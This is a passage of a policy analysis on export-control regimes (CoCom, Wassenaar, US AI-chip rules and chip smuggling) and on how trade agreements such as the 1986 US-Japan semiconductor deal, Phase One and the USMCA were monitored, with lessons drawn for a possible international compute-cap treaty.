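The Wassenaar Arrangement replaced a stricter body, the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls (CoCom), which the United States and its allies created in 1949 to keep military technology from the Soviet bloc. CoCom met in Paris, had no founding treaty and eventually grew to 17 members. For example, if a French company wanted to sell a listed computer to Hungary, the French government had to submit the sale to the committee before granting a licence, and any other member could veto it.

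Members reviewed the lists every few years and later moved to a rolling review that covered part of the list each year. They had particular trouble keeping the limits on computers current. The limits in force in the early 1980s dated from the mid-1970s, before most people had seen a personal computer. Members did not agree on new ones until July 1984, and until then exporters of ordinary equipment had to request an exception for each sale. The revision freed many small computers from control and tightened control of powerful ones.

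Keeping control lists current remained a problem after CoCom closed in March 1994. In 1996, American companies needed a licence to sell computers capable of more than 2,000 million theoretical operations per second to military buyers in countries such as China and Russia. By early 2002 the government had raised the limit to 190,000 million, mostly because commercial machines kept getting faster. That was a 95-fold increase in six years, equivalent to doubling about every eleven months. Wassenaar's members relaxed their computer controls again in December 2017, partly because limits based on performance quickly fall behind new machines, according to The Register's *Infosec controls relaxed a little after latest Wassenaar meeting* (2017).

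In all these cases, officials were loosening a limit that had become too strict. Companies lose sales when an export limit is outdated, so they press their governments to revise it. A compute cap becomes looser with age, so no company loses money while officials wait. A treaty would therefore lack the commercial pressure that has led governments to update export lists, which strengthens the case for scheduling reductions in the cap in advance.

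### Toshiba and Kongsberg

A current list does not help if nobody checks licence applications. Between 1982 and 1984 Toshiba Machine, a Japanese subsidiary of Toshiba, delivered eight computer-controlled milling machines to a shipyard in Leningrad. Kongsberg Våpenfabrikk, a Norwegian arms maker, supplied the control systems. CoCom's list already covered the machines, which could shape submarine propellers precisely enough to make them quieter. Toshiba Machine had described the machines to Japanese officials as a simpler model that did not need CoCom's approval.

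In late 1985 a former employee of a trading company involved in the sale wrote to CoCom. The committee had no investigators, so the matter went to the Japanese government, which questioned Toshiba Machine and accepted its denial. Japanese officials acted only in 1987, after the American government pressed them with further evidence. A court in Tokyo gave two executives suspended sentences and fined the company two million yen, then about $16,000. The US Congress imposed a harsher penalty, barring Toshiba Machine and Kongsberg from the American market for three years.

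Some American officials blamed the sale for quieter Soviet submarines, but the Soviet navy had started to reduce noise earlier, so the size of the damage is uncertain. The case is more informative about enforcement. Each member checked its own companies, and the Japanese government had little reason to doubt a large exporter. Japan later added licensing staff and raised its penalties, and scrutiny improved.

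### A veto over the list instead of the sale

CoCom's members agreed in 1992 to open participation to countries of Central Europe and the former Soviet Union, according to the Elcano Royal Institute's *Multilateral export controls* (2024). Talks on a successor began in November 1993, according to NTI. Russia became one of Wassenaar's 33 founding members in 1996, and it no longer made sense to let members block each other's sales to Moscow, as they could under CoCom.

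The new members still required consensus to change the list, but let each government make its own licensing decisions. If the United States refuses a licence to sell a listed laser to a buyer, Germany may still approve the same sale. If the laser is among the more sensitive dual-use items, Germany must then notify the other members, normally within 30 to 60 days, but they cannot stop the sale.

Letting each government decide which sales to license makes an outdated list less of a burden, since a government can approve a harmless sale without asking anyone. It also makes an up-to-date list less effective, because two governments can agree that a chip is dangerous and then license very different quantities to the same country. A compute agreement could not leave that much discretion to its parties, because a training run licensed in one country is as dangerous to the others as an unlicensed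 one.

### Updating the list with Russia as a member

After Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, the other Wassenaar members sought to control technology that the Russian army could use, but Russia could still block changes to the list. The European Commission's *White Paper on Export Controls* (2024) cites reports that Russia had blocked important controls on emerging technologies. Wassenaar's discussions are confidential, so outsiders cannot easily establish which entries Russia opposed or whether other members also had doubts. The other members cannot expel Russia because Wassenaar has no expulsion procedure and, as CSIS points out, they would need Russia's consent to create one.

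In 2024, according to the Wassenaar Arrangement, its members added controls on technology for producing certain metal powders used in 3D printing. EMSNow's *New EU and UK Export Controls on Emerging Technologies* (2025) therefore goes too far in describing progress as effectively stalled by a Russian veto on new dual-use listings since 2022. The explanatory note to the EU's next update, the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) …/... of 8.9.2025 amending Regulation (EU) 2021/821* (2025), is more careful, attributing the small number of changes in 2024 to Russia's behaviour.

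The Wassenaar Arrangement's latest plenary with published results met on 3 and 4 December 2025. Members updated entries on lasers, cameras, seabed surveying equipment and parachutes, and removed some temperature sensors and underwater lights that no longer had military significance. The *Statement Issued by the Plenary Chair on 2025 Outcomes* (2025) mentions no new controls on AI chips or quantum computers. The next plenary was due in December 2026.

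The Australia Group, a similar regime for chemical and biological items that does not include Russia, recently tightened its limit for machines that build DNA. According to National Law Review's *EU export control list update* (2026), the old entry covered machines that could make chains longer than 1,500 bases, and the new one starts at 500. The comparison is rough because the two regimes control different things, and one example proves little, but it shows that consensus can still produce stricter limits when the members want the same thing.

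Wassenaar is still valuable despite the deadlock because countries outside it copy its list. Taiwan, where most advanced AI chips are made, has adopted similar controls, as have Singapore and Israel. *General Debate Statement* (Molnár, 2026), by the head of Wassenaar's secretariat, reports regular discussions with 45 non-member countries. A smaller group of allies could decide faster but would have to persuade these governments again.

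### Parallel controls from 2024

Several members began to adopt the missing controls on their own. France restricted quantum computers and advanced semiconductors in February 2024. The United Kingdom followed in March, Canada in June and Italy in July, according to CSIS.

On 6 September the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) linked such national lists by requiring a licence to export certain quantum, chipmaking and 3D-printing items anywhere in the world, then exempting exports to countries with equivalent controls. The bureau's notice, *Commerce Control List Additions and Revisions* (2024), explains that the relevant regime had not yet adopted these items. A country that copies the American parameters gets easier trade in return, and no country has a veto. Eleven days later, BIS added Denmark, Finland and Japan to the table of eligible countries. By late 2024 eleven countries had adopted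 or announced similar controls, although not every country qualified for every item.

Under EU law, the Commission may add an item to the common list only if the member states have accepted a commitment to control it, which they normally do through a regime. On 23 May 2025, all 27 member states told the Commission that they had accepted such commitments, including as members of Wassenaar, though Wassenaar had not listed the items. The Commission then added EU-only entries, which took effect in November 2025, 22 months after it proposed this way around the veto in January 2024.

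The parallel lists now contain chip limits. The EU entry of 2025 covers chips with a total processing performance (TPP) of at least 6,000. TPP is the chip's speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it handles, which gives about 15,800 for an H100 (989 × 16). On 20 November 2026 the EU added data-centre chips with a TPP between 1,600 and 6,000 if their performance density, which is TPP divided by the chip's area in square millimetres, is at least 5.92.

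That change seems to have brought Nvidia's A100, the predecessor of the H100, under control. The A100 went on sale in 2020. Its TPP is about 4,992 and its area is 826 square millimetres, which gives a density of about 6.04. The United States adopted the EU's new thresholds, a TPP of 1,600 and a density of 5.92, in October 2023, three years before the EU did.

Separate control lists can leave gaps and confuse exporters. Goods move freely within the EU, so before it adopted common entries, a company could ship a product from a member state that controlled it to one that did not, and export it from there. South Korea added advanced computing chips to its list on 1 September 2026. Yulchon's *Korea’s Revised Export Control Of Strategic Items* (2026) attributes the additions to the four multilateral regimes, while National Law Review reports that the EU's chip entries did not come from regime decisions.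 A company trading in both markets has to compare the parameters in each list, since the origin of an entry doesn't show whether the two lists match.

### Four years of American chip rules

The United States had no regime to consult about its own chip limits and changed them repeatedly. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) published the first limits on 7 October 2022. Exporting a chip to China required a licence if the chip's total processing performance (TPP) was at least 4,800 and it could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more. BIS included the second condition because large training runs depend on fast links between chips.

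The controls covered only chips that met both conditions, so a designer could avoid them by making a chip that failed one. Within about a month, Nvidia was offering the A800, an A100 with its links slowed to 400 gigabytes per second. The H800 followed in 2023, with the H100's full computing speed but slower links. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its V3 model on 2,048 H800s.

In October 2023 BIS replaced the link speed criterion with performance density, as Mondaq's *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard* (2023) explains. This prevented designers from splitting one powerful chip into several small ones that each fell below the TPP limit. BIS also required exporters to notify officials before selling chips in a grey zone below the main limits, and extended licensing to more than 40 countries to stop shipments through third countries.

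Nvidia then designed the H20 with a TPP of about 2,368, just under the 2,400 threshold for one part of the grey zone. Its memory was faster than the H100's, which made it useful for running models after training. In April 2025 officials told Nvidia it needed a licence for the H20, citing the speed of its memory and links. They reversed the decision in July, and in August Nvidia agreed to give the government 15% of the revenue from the resulting sales.

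The diffusion rule of January 2025 tried to limit chip exports by country. Eighteen close partners could buy freely, while most others faced a national cap of roughly 50,000 H100s through 2027, not counting special authorisations. The rule also controlled the weights of closed models trained with at least 10^26 operations, so a compute threshold briefly became part of export law. Two days before the compliance date of 15 May 2025, BIS announced that it would not enforce the rule, arguing that it would burden companies and damage relations with countries outside the top group. Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance* (2025) notes that BIS announced no replacement. The rule's text remained in the regulations, unenforced, for another 18 months.

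President Trump then loosened the limits for China. In December 2025 he announced that Nvidia could sell China the H200, an H100 with more and faster memory, in return for 25% of the proceeds. In January 2026 BIS began to consider applications for such chips case by case instead of presuming it would refuse them. A chip's sales to China could not exceed half its sales in the United States, and a laboratory had to test the chips before shipment. The administration hoped to keep Chinese developers dependent on American technology, but few of them were ordering the chip by November.

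| Date | What officials measured | Main limit | Reason for the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | TPP and link speed | 4,800 and 600 GB/s | Military use of AI in China |
| October 2023 | TPP, or TPP with density | 4,800, or 1,600 with a density of 5.92 | Chips with slower links; shipments through other countries |
| January 2025 | Total TPP per country; training compute for model weights | About 790 million; 10^26 operations | Smuggling, rented chips and build-out abroad |
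| April 2025 | Memory and link speed | Licence for the H20 | A chip just below the 2023 limits |
| January 2026 | TPP and memory speed | Case-by-case review below 21,000 and 6,500 GB/s | Sales and influence in China |
| November 2026 | Total TPP available to a customer | 12 million | Rented access in third countries |

The November 2026 rule dealt with a gap officials had known about for years. A Chinese company that could not import chips could rent them from a data centre elsewhere. In ChinaTalk's *EMERGENCY EDITION*, recorded when the diffusion rule came out, the chip analyst Dylan Patel described ByteDance as a top customer of several American cloud companies. He also estimated that Malaysia had been adding about three gigawatts of data-centre capacity over a few years.

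Since 19 November 2026, a supplier has needed a licence if it knows its chips are going to a data centre that gives a company headquartered in China or another restricted country access to more than 12 million TPP. The rule covers data centres anywhere in the world. TechCrunch estimates that the limit equals about 750 H100s, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). At 40% utilisation, a customer just under the limit could finish a training run of 10^24 FLOP in about 39 days. Officials add up the capacity of data centres that share work, so a customer cannot avoid the limit by dividing one run between two linked sites. It could still rent 700 H100s from each of several unconnected operators and run separate jobs.

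The rule can also apply after delivery. If a data centre in Thailand starts renting its installed chips to a Chinese company above the limit, it needs authorisation, even though the original sale was lawful, as National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains. A supplier must check who owns the data centre's customers. If the operator withholds that information, officials presume the supplier knows of a prohibited use, according to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026).

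BIS also extended ordinary licensing to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. It had previously applied to about 40 countries, by the count in Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026). Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) also lists a new requirement for the United Arab Emirates, with an exception for preapproved companies such as those in the Gulf deals.

Companies designed chips to stay within each numerical limit faster than officials could respond. Nvidia took about a month to do this in 2022, and BIS took a year to close the gap. A rule that covers only chips exceeding several limits together is easy to avoid, so a treaty should cover any chip that exceeds one of them. It could also require notification for chips in a band below the limit, and let officials list a specific product immediately while they revise the general rule.

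### Smuggled chips and the people looking for them

Researchers at the Center for a New American Security estimated in 2025 that smugglers had brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000. The range is wide because the researchers had to infer the total from press reports, resale offers and trade patterns. Smuggling at the low end would be a minor problem, but 140,000 chips would be enough for several of the world's larger training clusters if one buyer could collect them all.

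The court cases are smaller but better documented. In November 2025 American prosecutors charged four people over a scheme that allegedly sent 400 A100s to China through Malaysia and Thailand. The next month they announced Operation Gatekeeper, an investigation into the export or attempted export of at least $160 million worth of H100s and H200s. A Texas company and its owner had pleaded guilty. Prosecutors alleged that people in the network had replaced Nvidia's labels with those of an invented company. At about $31,000 a chip, $160 million would buy about 5,000 H100s, less than 4% of the middle estimate for 2024. Other cases are still under investigation, so prosecutors may have found a larger share.

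BIS also uses end-use checks, which are visits or inquiries to confirm that an exported item is where the buyer said it would be and is being used as stated. It completed more than 1,500 in the 2023 fiscal year, a record at the time, but these covered every kind of controlled product, from machine tools to aircraft parts. BIS has few officers for this work, and in early 2025 one was responsible for all of Southeast Asia and Australia. Even if that officer only visited data centres in Malaysia, they could not also watch the other countries through which smugglers move chips.

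American officers also need the host government's permission. China's Ministry of Commerce had long delayed checks there. In October 2022 BIS announced that if a government prevented a check for 60 days, it would put the company on a list that makes exports to it harder, and after another 60 days it could move the company to a much stricter list. The ministry began to cooperate, and in December BIS took about 25 Chinese companies off the first list after successful checks. The deadline and penalty seem to have worked where repeated requests had not. But the penalty fell on Chinese companies that wanted American goods, so it would matter less to a company that had stopped buying them.

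### Acting alone

A government acting alone can be fast. BIS restricted the H20 with a letter to one company, whereas a Wassenaar proposal has to wait for the December plenary. A government acting alone also doesn't need other members' votes, so they can't demand concessions in return. The United States has unusual reach because foreign suppliers also have to follow its rules, since so much of the world's chip industry depends on American designs, software and machines.

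A unilateral rule is also easy to reverse. In September 2025, BIS extended its restrictions on listed companies to any firm in which they owned at least half, because a listed company could otherwise buy through a subsidiary. China responded in October with much wider controls on rare earths. The rule had been in force for about six weeks when the two governments made a truce, in which the United States traded the rule's suspension for access to minerals. *BIS Suspends "Affiliates Rule" For One Year* (Swanson, 2025) reports that the suspension lasts until 10 November 2026.

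In 2023, before its rare-earth controls, China restricted exports of gallium and germanium, which chipmakers use, and then graphite. The Chinese government cited security, but many observers saw the restrictions as a response to the American chip rules because of their timing. Such exchanges harm both sides, and companies in third countries lose supplies because of a dispute in which they have no say.

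The United States also learns little about chips it did not help to supply. American companies exempt from the new licensing rules for the five added countries must report monthly to BIS, and exporters must keep records of the checks on data centres' customers. American officials cannot learn from these reports and records how many processors Huawei has made or where they are. China gets no equivalent reports from Washington and has no reason to volunteer its own.

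Third countries are starting to collect such information themselves. In November 2026 Malaysia's trade minister said the country's data centres would have to disclose their graphics chip imports and power use, according to The Vanguard USA. The Malaysian government would then hold a partial register of AI chips, which it could share with the United States, China or neither.

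## What do trade agreements show about committee review?

In 1986 the United States and Japan signed a chip agreement and spent the next ten years arguing over how to carry it out. It covered prices and sales, so nobody had to show what a chip was computing. But the two governments had to define products, collect company data, update figures every quarter and decide whether a promise had been broken. Parties to a compute agreement would have to do the same.

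### Price floors under the 1986 semiconductor agreement

The dispute began over memory chips, a market that Japanese companies dominated by the early 1980s. American chipmakers accused them of dumping, or selling abroad for less than a product costs to make or less than its price at home. By March 1986 the US Commerce Department had announced provisional duties of up to 188%, as Irwin recounts in *Trade Politics and the Semiconductor Industry* (1996). The Japanese government settled at the end of July, and the agreement was formally signed on 2 September.

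For the two main types of memory chip, the monitoring worked like this:

1. Each Japanese exporter reported its production costs and its American sales to the Commerce Department.
2. Every quarter, the department calculated the company's average cost for each product and added a profit of 8%.
3. The company could not sell that product in the United States for less than the resulting price.

A company that made a chip for $2.00 therefore had a price floor of $2.16, while a rival that made it for $1.50 could charge as little as $1.62. The separate floors let efficient companies keep cutting their prices. *The 1991 U.S.-Japan Semiconductor Agreement* (Bartl, 1992) counts 35 kinds of data that the system required, including shipping costs and discounts.

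For a wider list of chips, such as microprocessors, exporters sent their data to Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry (MITI). Either government could ask to add a product that met agreed criteria, but removing one required both governments' consent. GATT's *Arrangement Concerning Trade in Semiconductor Products* (1986) also required consultations three times a year for the first two years and twice a year after that. Emergency talks had to start within 14 days of a request. A compute agreement could copy the rule on products, so that one party alone could add a new processor but not remove one.

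The Commerce Department issued its first price floors in August 1986, before the formal signing. Officials revised the floors every quarter, but the first ones were out of date when they took effect because they were based on old production data. Chipmakers' costs fall quickly as they gain experience with a product, so the floors were too high, and by late September the American price of one common memory chip had almost doubled. Computer companies protested, chipmakers supplied better data, and the next quarter's floors were lower.

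Sales in other countries caused a longer dispute. Japan had agreed to take "appropriate actions" against dumping in the United States, but for third countries the text required it only to monitor costs and prices "as appropriate". American negotiators believed Japan had promised to stop dumping everywhere, but MITI later denied any such promise. Traders bought cheap chips in Asia, flew them to Canada or Mexico and smuggled them into the United States. A car boot could hold about 25,000 chips, so a price gap of $2 made one trip worth up to $50,000.

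Japanese officials denied that third-country dumping was happening. The trade agreement provided for company reports and regular consultations, but American negotiators ended up relying on a covert purchase for evidence. Irwin writes that in March 1987 the Central Intelligence Agency lured sales agents of the Japanese company Oki into selling memory chips below the floor price in Hong Kong, and that the negotiators showed the invoices to their Japanese counterparts.

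MITI also had trouble making Japanese companies comply. It had no legal power to order them to produce less, so it published demand forecasts, recommended output cuts and delayed export licences for companies that ignored it. Irwin says MITI recommended a 10% cut in February 1987, while Bartl reports that it told companies to cut production by 32%. The Japanese subsidiary of Texas Instruments, an American chipmaker that gained from the agreement, was reportedly one of the least cooperative companies.

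European governments had no part in the deal but had to pay the higher prices. They complained under the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), the forerunner of the World Trade Organization (WTO). In 1988 a panel ruled that Japan's monitoring of export prices to third countries broke GATT rules, and Japan said it would stop. A two-government compute agreement that restricted chip sales to everyone else could provoke similar complaints, although the parties would probably claim the national security exception.

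### The 20% side letter and the 1987 tariffs

American chipmakers also wanted to sell more in Japan. The public text set no target for this, but the Los Angeles Times (1986) reported that a private side letter was expected to mention 20% of the Japanese market, more than double the American companies' share. In the letter, which Irwin reprints, the Japanese government "recognizes the U.S. semiconductor industry's expectation" that the foreign share will grow to at least slightly above 20% in five years. It also "considers that this can be realized" and welcomes the prospect. According to the letter, the outcome depends on competition, sales efforts, Japanese buyers and both governments.

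The American government treated this as a commitment, but the Japanese government said it had only acknowledged what American companies hoped for. Both had reason to keep the letter secret, because a government-arranged market share looked like a cartel. Secrecy hurt the American side more, because its officials could not publish the text to support their reading. The Office of the US Trade Representative even kept the letter from other American agencies.

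The two sides had not agreed on a timetable for reaching 20% either. The public text called for "gradual and steady" improvement. Foreign companies had 8.5% of the market in the second quarter of 1986, so a steady rise to 20% over five years would have required about 0.6 percentage points a quarter. At that rate, the share would have been about 9.7% at the end of 1986, but it was 8.6%.

In January 1987 the US government gave Japan 60 days to show that it was enforcing the agreement. On 27 March President Ronald Reagan announced tariffs, citing Japan's "inability to enforce" it, according to his statement in The American Presidency Project's archive. From 17 April, the US charged a 100% tariff on $300 million a year in imports of Japanese laptops, desktop computers, televisions and power tools. American officials attributed $135 million of this to dumping in third countries and $165 million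 to the lack of progress on market share.

The response came quickly, seven and a half months after the signing, but the evidence for it was thin. The promise ran for five years, and the American government had figures for only two quarters when it prepared the tariffs. The share for early 1987 had risen slightly to 9.0%, but that figure became known too late to affect the decision.

The tariffs changed behaviour, at least on prices. Japanese companies followed MITI's directions more closely, and some MITI officials were reportedly pleased to have the threat to point to. By November 1987 the American government was satisfied that the dumping had stopped and had removed all $135 million of the tariffs tied to it. The other $165 million stayed until 1991. Bartl notes that some importers avoided the tariff on computers by removing enough chips from circuit boards for customs officers to class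 the boards as parts, then putting the chips back once the boards had entered the country.

### The 1991 renewal and the end of the targets

Computer manufacturers were the main American losers from the price floors, but they had no organisation to fight the floors until 1989, when several of the largest formed a lobby group. The two industries made opposite demands, so the US Trade Representative told them to settle their differences themselves. They agreed that the floors should go and that the 20% target should stay for another year. Most of this went into the new five-year agreement of June 1991. The old agreement's expiry date gave computer manufacturers a fixed occasion to change the terms, which they had not managed to do during the earlier consultations.

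The two governments moved the 20% figure from the side letter to the public text, set a deadline of the end of 1992, and added that the figure was "neither a guarantee, a ceiling, nor a floor". Japan accepted this in return for the removal of the remaining tariffs.

The two governments also had to agree on how to calculate the foreign share of the market. Tech Monitor reported before the renewal that the Americans put it at 13.1% and the Japanese at 17.9%. The share is foreign sales divided by total sales, so it depends on what counts as a sale. Japanese electronics companies made many chips for their own products, and Irwin notes that if those chips were left out, foreign companies already had nearly 20% of the market in the mid-1980s by the American industry's own figures. The 1991 text therefore included rules for the calculation, which the 1986 agreement lacked. A footnote to the 1991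 text, in *Japan-United States* (1992), requires consistent valuation of products.

The figures below are Irwin's, except those for 1988 and 2000, which come from the Wikipedia article *1986 U.S.–Japan Semiconductor Agreement*.

| Period | Foreign share of Japan's chip market |
|---|---|
| Second quarter of 1986 | 8.5% |
| Second half of 1986 | 8.6% |
| First quarter of 1987 | 9.0% |
| 1988 | About 10% |
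| Third quarter of 1989 | 13.6% |
| First quarter of 1991 | 13.4% |
| Fourth quarter of 1992 | 20.2% |
| Mid-1993 | About 18% |
| 2000 | Over 30% |

Almost nobody expected the result for late 1992. In March of that year, the American industry had published a report describing the agreement as close to failure. When the share fell again in 1993, the US Trade Representative asked for emergency consultations. A MITI official told the *Wall Street Journal* that the more the Americans emphasized the decline, the more certain his ministry was that it would never sign such an agreement again.

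When the second US-Japan semiconductor agreement ended in 1996, the two governments replaced it with one signed in Vancouver that had no market-share target. Industry associations from the two countries set up a council that later became the World Semiconductor Council, which also has members from Europe, South Korea, Taiwan and China. It meets every year and sends recommendations to a separate meeting of governments. The two bodies have worked on tariffs, counterfeit chips and industrial emissions, where most members want similar things. Neither body has the power to settle a dispute like the one between the United States and Japan in 1987, and members have not asked them to settle one.

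### What the monitoring caused and what it cost

Economists disagree about whether the agreement raised the foreign share. Irwin, a critic of the deal, thinks the gradual rise probably came from MITI's pressure on Japanese buyers and from American companies' greater presence in Japan. MITI surveyed companies about their purchasing plans, so the companies knew officials were watching. A weak Japanese economy also helped raise the share in 1992. The Heritage Foundation's *Let the U.S.-Japan Semiconductor Agreement Expire* credits private companies instead.

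Another possible explanation is that Japanese buyers wanted more of what American companies made best, such as Intel's processors. The economist Kenneth Flamm found that most of the gain came from foreign companies selling more within existing product categories. Parsons (1999) reports this result in *Stylized Facts of Firm-Level Investment Behavior in the Semiconductor Industry* but considers it hard to separate the effect of government pressure from that of changes in the market. According to Tech Monitor, Japanese officials and companies privately accepted that the share would have been lower without the agreement. Pressure on buyers therefore probably had some effect, but nobody has measured how much.

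The costs are clearer. The production cuts reduced supply just as demand for computers recovered, and the price of a common memory chip rose from about $2.20 at the end of 1986 to $3.50 two years later, although such prices normally fall. Reason's *When the Chips Are Down* cites an estimate by Flamm that the agreement added more than $100 to the price of a $600 computer. Irwin cites a rough calculation by Gary Hufbauer and Kimberly Elliott, in which American buyers lost $1.2 billion, American chipmakers gained $260 million and foreign chipmakers gained $835 million. By the same calculation, the agreement accounted for about 2,300 American jobs, each costing buyers about $520,000.

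So the Japanese companies accused of dumping were among the main winners. By one estimate, they made $1.2 billion in 1988 on a single type of memory chip. MITI's guidance had helped them limit output together, which competing companies would normally struggle to do. Higher prices also helped South Korean companies enter the market.

Flamm argues that MITI also held back investment in new factories. Parsons tested this against company accounts and found mixed evidence. Investment at Toshiba, the largest maker of these chips, stayed flat relative to production, but at NEC it rose sharply.

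A limit on AI chips could have the same side effect. If governments cap production, the few companies that make the chips could charge more, and they might support the cap for that reason. A review body should therefore examine prices and who gains from the limit, as well as whether the parties are complying with it.

### The Phase One deal

The Phase One trade agreement, which the United States and China signed on 15 January 2020, had a much fuller schedule of meetings. Each government set up an office to evaluate the deal and resolve disputes. Designated officials were to meet every month, their deputy ministers every quarter, and the US Trade Representative and a Chinese vice premier every six months. A complaint could rise through these three levels in about 90 days. If the two sides still disagreed, the complaining government could suspend one of its obligations or impose a proportionate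 penalty. The other side had promised not to retaliate against a penalty imposed in good faith, and if it thought the penalty was in bad faith, its remedy was to leave the deal.

China's most measurable promise was to buy $200 billion more American goods and services over 2020 and 2021 than it would have at 2017 levels. Chad Bown of the Peterson Institute for International Economics compared the targets with trade data each month. By his final count, China bought less than 60% of the total it had promised and none of the extra $200 billion, since its purchases fell short of even the 2017 level. It came closest in farm goods, at 83% of the target, and did worst in energy, at 37%.

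Phase One had more frequent scheduled meetings than the 1986 US-Japan agreement, and its published text set yearly targets. Its results were still worse, for several reasons. The targets were probably out of reach from the start, as Bown had warned, and the pandemic then cut trade and travel within weeks of the signing. The Chinese government could direct state companies to buy soybeans, but it could not easily make private companies and tourists spend more in America. American policy was also inconsistent, because the goods China had agreed to buy included semiconductors while the US government was tightening its controls on chips for Huawei.

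The United States could have imposed a penalty after 90 days but did not. It already had tariffs on most Chinese imports, so it had less left to threaten, and a penalty might have ended the parts of the deal that were working. It waited until October 2025 to open a formal investigation into China's compliance, almost four years after the purchase period ended. The 1987 tariffs on Japan, by contrast, covered products that American buyers could mostly get elsewhere, and Japan depended on the United States both for its defence and as an export market.

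The chip industry's position had changed too. Bown's *How the United States marched the semiconductor industry into its trade war* describes how the industry led the 1980s dispute with Japan but joined the one with China reluctantly. In the 1980s, American chipmakers checked the market share every quarter and lobbied for a response. Few companies pressed as hard for penalties over Phase One, because many were earning money in China.

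### Questions and peer review at the WTO

The WTO reviews its members' trade policies in two ways without imposing penalties. The first is through committees, such as those on technical standards and on food safety. For example, if India plans a new safety test for imported toys, it notifies the technical standards committee in advance. At the next meeting, the European Union can raise a "specific trade concern" and ask why the test is necessary. India answers in front of the other members, and the EU can repeat the question at every meeting until it is satisfied or gives up. In practice, many WTO notifications arrive late or never.

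In a 2013 study, Henrik Horn, Petros Mavroidis and Erik Wijkström examined several hundred concerns that members had raised in these two committees since 1995 and found that very few became formal disputes. They interpret this as a sign that the discussions defuse conflicts, which is plausible because a government can change a draft more easily than a law in force. But some members may have dropped a concern because a lawsuit would have cost more than the measure did, and a count of disputes does not distinguish these cases from those in which a government changed its rule.

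Committee questions have achieved less when security was involved. At a WTO meeting in April 2023, China asked the United States, Japan and the Netherlands about their reported agreement to restrict exports of chipmaking equipment. The three governments reportedly replied that the WTO was the wrong place for security matters, and the restrictions stayed in place. Governments would probably respond similarly to questions about military data centres unless a compute agreement ruled out such answers.

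The second form is the Trade Policy Review. The WTO's secretariat writes a report on a member's whole trade policy, the government writes its own, and the other members submit written questions and discuss both reports over two sessions. The four largest traders are reviewed every three years, the next sixteen every five years and most others every seven. Under the WTO's rules, a review cannot be used as a basis for enforcing specific obligations or bringing a dispute. Governments can answer more openly because an admission in a review is not supposed to become evidence against them.

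There is little evidence that these reviews change policy. Valentin Zahrnt, in a 2009 paper for the European Centre for International Political Economy, argued that they had little influence on domestic debate, partly because few people outside trade ministries hear about them. Preparing for a review can still help a government with a small staff, because its ministries have to collect their own rules. A similar review of compute policy every three years could help governments learn how others define a cluster or license a data centre, but it would be too slow and legally too weak to deal with a breach.

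### The 2026 review of the North American trade agreement

The US–Mexico–Canada Agreement (USMCA) took effect on 1 July 2020 for 16 years, with scheduled decisions on whether to extend it. The first came due on its sixth anniversary in 2026, when each government had to state whether it wanted another 16-year term. If all three had agreed, the agreement would have run until 2042. If any of them declined, they would meet every year to reconsider, and the agreement would end in 2036 unless they extended it before then.

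Canada and Mexico asked to extend the North American trade agreement, but the United States refused on 1 July 2026. Trade Representative Jamieson Greer said the United States would keep negotiating over the agreement's shortcomings and US trade deficits with both countries. The Trump administration put those deficits at $210.6 billion, according to Outlook India's *Trump Buries His Own North American Trade Deal*. Business Report's *US opts to renegotiate rather than extend North American trade pact* reports that the administration also wanted more manufacturing in the United States and stricter rules against Chinese companies using Mexico to avoid American tariffs.

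Little changed legally that day. Companies could still claim the lower tariffs, and the dispute procedures stayed in place, as The National Law Review's *USMCA Joint Review Triggers Annual Reviews* explains. Any party can leave on six months' notice, but the United States had not given notice.

In July, Canada's former chief negotiator, Steve Verheul, predicted that the negotiations would probably last beyond the American midterm elections and perhaps into 2027, according to Buffalo Toronto Public Media's *Trump rejects extension of North American trade deal* (2026). They were still unfinished in November. Canadian prime minister Mark Carney met Trump for just under 20 minutes on 18 November and described the talks as "two steps forward, one step back", according to Percival's *Canada, Mexico Press Trump to Renew USMCA Trade Pact* (2026).

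So far, the review has created uncertainty for companies. A car parts factory can take decades to pay for itself, and its owner now knows the tariff rules for at most ten years. The Legal 500's *The USMCA After July 1, 2026, Review* (2026) predicts that some companies will hesitate to invest and says the United States could use each yearly review to demand concessions. These are lawyers' predictions, and it is too early for data on investment. Separate American tariffs, such as those on steel and aluminium, also make it hard to tell how much of any hesitation the review causes.

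The clause did prevent a sudden collapse, because a refusal started a ten-year countdown during which the old rules still apply and the parties can change their minds. A long countdown suits tariffs, which do not weaken with time, but a fixed compute cap would become about 59,000 times looser over ten years if progress were threefold each year. The drafters of a compute treaty would therefore need to separate the decision to renew it from the schedule for lowering the cap. Otherwise, a government that wanted a looser cap could get one by refusing to renew.

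### Why trade breaches are easier to handle

Trade committees have an advantage that a compute committee would lack, because breaches of trade rules are usually visible. A tariff appears in a customs schedule, and purchases appear in both countries' statistics. Even the chips smuggled in 1986 left a trace, because prices in Asia and America differed. A secret training run might not affect any price or customs figure.

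Companies also look for breaches on the government's behalf. American chipmakers monitored Japan because they lost sales when it fell short of its commitments. But a secret training run might harm everyone a little without any one company losing a customer. A competitor might become suspicious if a laboratory released a surprisingly good model, but by then the training would be over, and a government could choose not to release the model at all.

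The injured party in a trade dispute can also receive compensation, through tariff cuts on other goods or permission to raise its own tariffs by a similar amount. A two-year delay in settling the dispute costs money. A government that discovers a rival's banned AI model after two years cannot recover its earlier position this way, because tariffs would not remove the model.

The comparison works better for the routine parts of a compute agreement. Deliveries under a chip supply deal are ordinary trade, and no inspector is needed for a buyer to complain about receiving 8,000 chips instead of 10,000. Officials who keep a register or convert new chips into H100-equivalents would face the same arguments over definitions that the Americans and Japanese had over market share. Those arguments can wait a few months for a meeting.

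### The US–China Board of Trade

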